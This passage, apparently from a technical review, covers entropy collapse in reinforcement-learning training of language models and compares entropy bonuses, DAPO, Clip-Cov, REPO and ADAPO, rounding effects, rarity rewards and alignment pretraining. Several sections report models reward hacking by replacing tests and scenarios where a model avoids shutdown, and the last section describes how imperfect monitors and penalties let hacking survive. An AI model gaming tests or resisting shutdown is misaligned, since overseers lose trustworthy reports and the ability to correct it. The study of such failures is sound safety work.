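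The optimizer's state also matters, because optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, and averages from the collapsed run would continue to push the policy in the old direction. The new settings are meant to prevent the resumed run from repeating the first one, although random sampling alone might also have made it turn out differently.

*Long-MDR* concludes that the rescue found strategies the collapsed policy could no longer reach, but the experiment shows only that the collapsed policy did not improve under the old settings. To show that the strategies were unreachable, the researchers would have to continue training the collapsed model with the rescue's stronger bonus and lower learning rate. Rolling back without changing the settings would also help show which change mattered.

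The trigger may also fire late, because it waits for the score to level off. In four other runs of Verma's search agent, the number of turns per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening once this number passes about 1.5 times its usual level, a threshold based on those runs. The number of turns is specific to search agents, but unlike average token entropy, it measures what the agent does.

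### How preventive methods change the update

An entropy bonus raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they lead to reward. Verma argues that no constant bonus can work for a whole run, because the pressure toward collapse changes during training. Cui and colleagues did find a constant setting that kept entropy stable, but it did not improve accuracy.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changes the clipping instead. It keeps the lower limit at the usual 20% and raises the upper one from 20% to 28%. This mainly helps unlikely tokens, since a token at 90% can rise by only 11% before it reaches 100%. A token that starts at 1% and rises by the maximum each round needs about 22 rounds of sampling to reach 50% under the usual limit and about 16 under DAPO's.

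Clip-Cov identifies the tokens that lower entropy most. For each token in a batch, it calculates how far the token's probability and advantage are above their averages, then multiplies the two differences. A large product marks a token that was already likely and that the update would make more likely. Clip-Cov drops a few of these tokens from the update. KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed alongside it, applies a KL penalty to such tokens instead. Both methods slow the growth of common choices, but neither produces successful examples of a behavior that the policy doesn't try.

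Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two more methods, REPO and ADAPO. REPO adjusts each token's advantage according to its probability:

$$A' = A - \beta\,(\ln\pi - \overline{\ln\pi})$$

where the bar denotes the average log-probability at that position. One version, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus. It needs no extra memory, because it uses only the probability of the sampled token, which the training step has already computed. The version in the main experiments, REPO-R, also scales the adjustment by the size of the advantage:

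$$A' = A - \zeta\,|A|\ln\pi$$

With $\zeta$ at 0.05, the highest value the team allowed, REPO-R changes an advantage of +1 to +1.23 and an advantage of −1 to −0.77 for a token with a probability of 1%. The token's probability therefore rises more after a success and falls less after a failure. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and REPO-R has no effect, whereas an entropy bonus would still push toward randomness.

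A controller measures the policy's entropy at the start of training, then doubles $\zeta$ whenever entropy falls below that level and halves it whenever entropy rises above it. If entropy stays too high, $\zeta$ becomes negative and pushes entropy down. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clip limit in a similar way. The limit starts at 28%, loosens to at most 32% when entropy is low, and tightens to no less than 20% when entropy is high.

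These methods would help a rare exploit as much as a rare honest solution. In the coding runs where the model could replace the tests, the exploit initially appeared in 0.09% of rollouts. If a single token with that probability commits the policy to the exploit, REPO-R at its highest setting increases that token's positive advantage by about 35%. Petrenko and colleagues measured task scores and entropy but not reward hacking, so the practical effect is unknown. Sampling more rollouts, the other common remedy, made hacking start earlier in the coding runs.

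### What the extra entropy bought

Petrenko and colleagues tested the methods on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps, and on AIME math problems with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over three runs. The entropy figures compare the best checkpoint with the starting model.

| Method | AppWorld: change in entropy | AppWorld: hard tasks solved | AIME: change in entropy | AIME 2025: problems solved |
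|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −57% | 46% | +40% | 36% |
| GRPO with adjustable entropy bonus | +27% | 49% | not reported | not reported |
| REPO-R | +7% | 54% | +117% | 35% |
| DAPO | +298% | 52% | +519% | 31% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 58% | +198% | 34% |
| RLOO | −36% | 61% | +28% | 39% |

On AppWorld, every other method did better than GRPO, which lost the most entropy. This is good evidence that a severe loss of entropy can accompany worse learning. But RLOO, which did best, also lost more than a third of its entropy. RLOO updates the policy once on each batch of fresh rollouts, while the other methods reuse each batch for several updates. Petrenko and colleagues argue that the repeated updates amplify the loss of entropy. Repeated updates may also make learning worse in ways that an entropy bonus doesn't fix.

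On AIME, the higher a method's entropy, the lower its accuracy, across all five methods. DAPO increased entropy sixfold and solved the fewest problems. Much of that added entropy was probably just randomness. The team suggests that earlier training had optimized Qwen3 heavily for AIME, leaving little to explore. If so, a developer should not aim for the same entropy on every task.

On the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, an adjustable bonus avoided the swings in Verma's runs. With the controller, entropy on AppWorld ended 6% below its starting value, compared with 64% below under plain GRPO. The share of hard tasks solved rose from 21% to 26%. ADAPO kept entropy just as steady and solved 30%, so how a method preserves entropy seems to matter as well as how much it preserves.

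Petrenko and colleagues emphasize the total entropy over a run, since a policy that explores throughout has more chances to learn than one whose entropy recovers only at the end. Runs with higher total entropy tended to have higher test accuracy but, as in the earlier reasoning runs, this correlation does not show that entropy caused the improvement.

### Entropy lost to rounding

Some entropy collapse may come from rounding error. Clipping depends on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which training software often computes from log-probabilities rounded to a 16-bit format called bfloat16. For a token with a probability of about 1%, adjacent log-probabilities in this format are about 0.031 apart, so rounding both log-probabilities can shift the ratio by about 3%.

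Petrenko and colleagues proved that these errors make the ratio slightly too high on average. As a result, tokens that are becoming more likely reach the upper clip too soon, and those becoming less likely reach the lower clip too late. This works against DAPO, which is meant to let the probability of rising tokens increase further before clipping.

For a token with 1% probability, the average error in their formula is less than 0.01%, so the proof alone doesn't show that the bias is large enough to matter. The measurements are more convincing, because more tokens hit the upper limit and fewer hit the lower one with rounding. Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but small groups of tokens can have a large effect on entropy, as Clip-Cov also shows.

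Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and switched training to float16, another 16-bit format that stores numbers more precisely over a narrower range. With both changes, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly in the 8-billion-parameter model instead of collapsing. A developer who saw only the first run might have concluded that DAPO could not preserve exploration. They suggest that some earlier reports of collapse may have had the same cause. It's worth checking the number format before adding an entropy bonus, because the bonus might just compensate for a software problem.

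### Learning a second task

Training the model on a second task is a better test of whether entropy preserves useful alternatives. Petrenko and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME and then AppWorld, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. In both orders, models trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while models trained with DAPO or REPO-R began it with more entropy and learned more. The results are averages over three runs.

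The experiment supports the idea that narrowing on one task can make later learning harder. But each model seems to have used the same algorithm for both tasks, and GRPO also did worse than the others when it started on AppWorld from scratch. Part of the gap could therefore come from how the model learned the second task rather than from what it lost during the first. Switching the GRPO-trained model to REPO-R for the second task would help separate these explanations. If the model then caught up, its missing behaviors were still reachable.

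### Extra reward for rare answers

Token entropy can rise because of wording alone, so a more direct approach is to give extra reward to complete solutions that the policy is unlikely to produce. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) does this by adding a reward based on how a solution's probability ranks within its batch.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a group of eight attempts contains three failures and five correct solutions, four using a common method and one using a rare method. GRPO normally gives every correct solution an advantage of 0.77. If a developer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each of the four common solutions, their advantages fall to 0.67 and the rare solution's rises to 1.15.

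The effect is stronger when all eight solutions are correct. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from such a group. If the seven common solutions receive the same deduction as before, the rare one gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A deduction of 0.02 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So once the policy solves a problem reliably, even a small bonus for rarity can dominate the update.

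A bonus for rare correct solutions counters the growth of an early lead among equally good solutions, as does the penalty of Lochab and colleagues for uneven use of correct answers. However, the bonus acts only on solutions that appear in the batch, and an unlikely text may be a long or oddly worded version of the usual solution. If the test is flawed, the text may also be an exploit. In the example with five correct solutions, the rare one would have received the same advantage of 1.15 if it had passed by replacing the tests. The safety of the bonus therefore depends on how reliably the check identifies correct solutions.

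### Choosing which behavior starts ahead

Developers can also try to make good behavior more common before RL begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this by adding synthetic documents about AI to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch. The documents made up about 1% of the data and showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in another's.

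The team tested the models with scenarios that offered a good and a bad action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Training with documents about good behavior lowered the rate to 9%. On scenarios for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary data helped less, reducing the 45% rate to 31%.

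The difference persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, but adding the documents only in the last 1% of pre-training gave most of the benefit with much less compute. After post-training, without the system prompt, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

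A behavior's frequency before post-training doesn't always determine its frequency afterward. The model trained on text about bad behavior chose the bad action 51% of the time before post-training, but afterward it chose that action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that this exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target.

The study measured safety directly, but only by having the model choose between two written options. It did not test RL with automatically checked rewards, where a head start would have to survive exploration and selection. The study's documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

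Geodesic Research, which led this study, now plans to test whether a well-aligned checkpoint can withstand RL by preparing large open models in different ways and then putting them through realistic agent training. It argues that RL for long tasks may teach misaligned habits that later training can't easily remove, so developers should keep the model from exploring them. This is a research agenda, with arguments but no results yet. Geodesic Research also notes that some of the benefit of alignment pre-training has already degraded in replications.

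The nearest experimental support comes from *Countdown-Code* by Khalifa and colleagues, where removing a small number of cheating examples before RL kept hacking near zero. This shows that the starting checkpoint can matter a great deal when the exploit is hard to find. In the three-action model, though, a favorable starting point only delays an exploit that earns more reward, so lasting protection would also require changing the exploit's reward.

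### Taking the reward away from the exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared several ways of keeping alternatives alive in their LeetCode runs. Without intervention, the trained model hacked in 79% of its answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests.

Researchers used monitors to flag hacks during training. In some runs, a flagged rollout lost the reward for passing the tests. In others, the researchers screened it out of the update. A perfect monitor reduced hacking to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Models trained with either method also solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole, which the researchers did not expect and could not explain.

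Screening was less effective because it removed only rollouts that both cheated and gave a wrong solution. Rollouts that solved the problem but also replaced the tests still earned reward, so the habit of replacing tests continued to grow. In this case, preserving an alternative made training less safe.

Imperfect monitors gave less reliable protection, and the outcome varied between runs:

- A probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, was right only about 80% of the time during training. As a penalty it kept hacking at 0% in all three runs. With screening, one of the three runs learned to hack.
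- Another language model, used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Its penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three runs with screening learned to hack. Both versions substantially reduced the model's ability to solve problems.
- A monitor with 10% of its labels deliberately reversed allowed an average hacking rate of 15% when used as a penalty, because one of its three runs learned to hack.

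A 90% accurate monitor can fail because the penalty is too small to offset the hacks it misses. A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5, and a penalty of 3 reduced this to 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong program. If the monitor misses one hack in ten, the average hack earns 0.8, which is still more than a wrong program earns. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 to remove that advantage. But a larger penalty would also further reduce the reward for any honest solutions the monitor wrongly flags, and coding performance already fell as monitors became less accurate. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did.

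The team also tried inoculation prompts, which it removed for testing. These gave some protection, but the results varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt reduced coding performance the most. With this much variation, three repetitions are a small sample for any of these methods. More would be affordable, since a basic run took about three hours on four GPUs and a run with a probe cost about $60.

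Unlike the entropy experiments, this benchmark measured both hacking and the ability to do the task. It does not show whether successful monitoring made the exploit unreachable or only suppressed it. To find out, the researchers could continue RL on the protected models with the loophole open and the monitor off, and measure how soon hacking begins.
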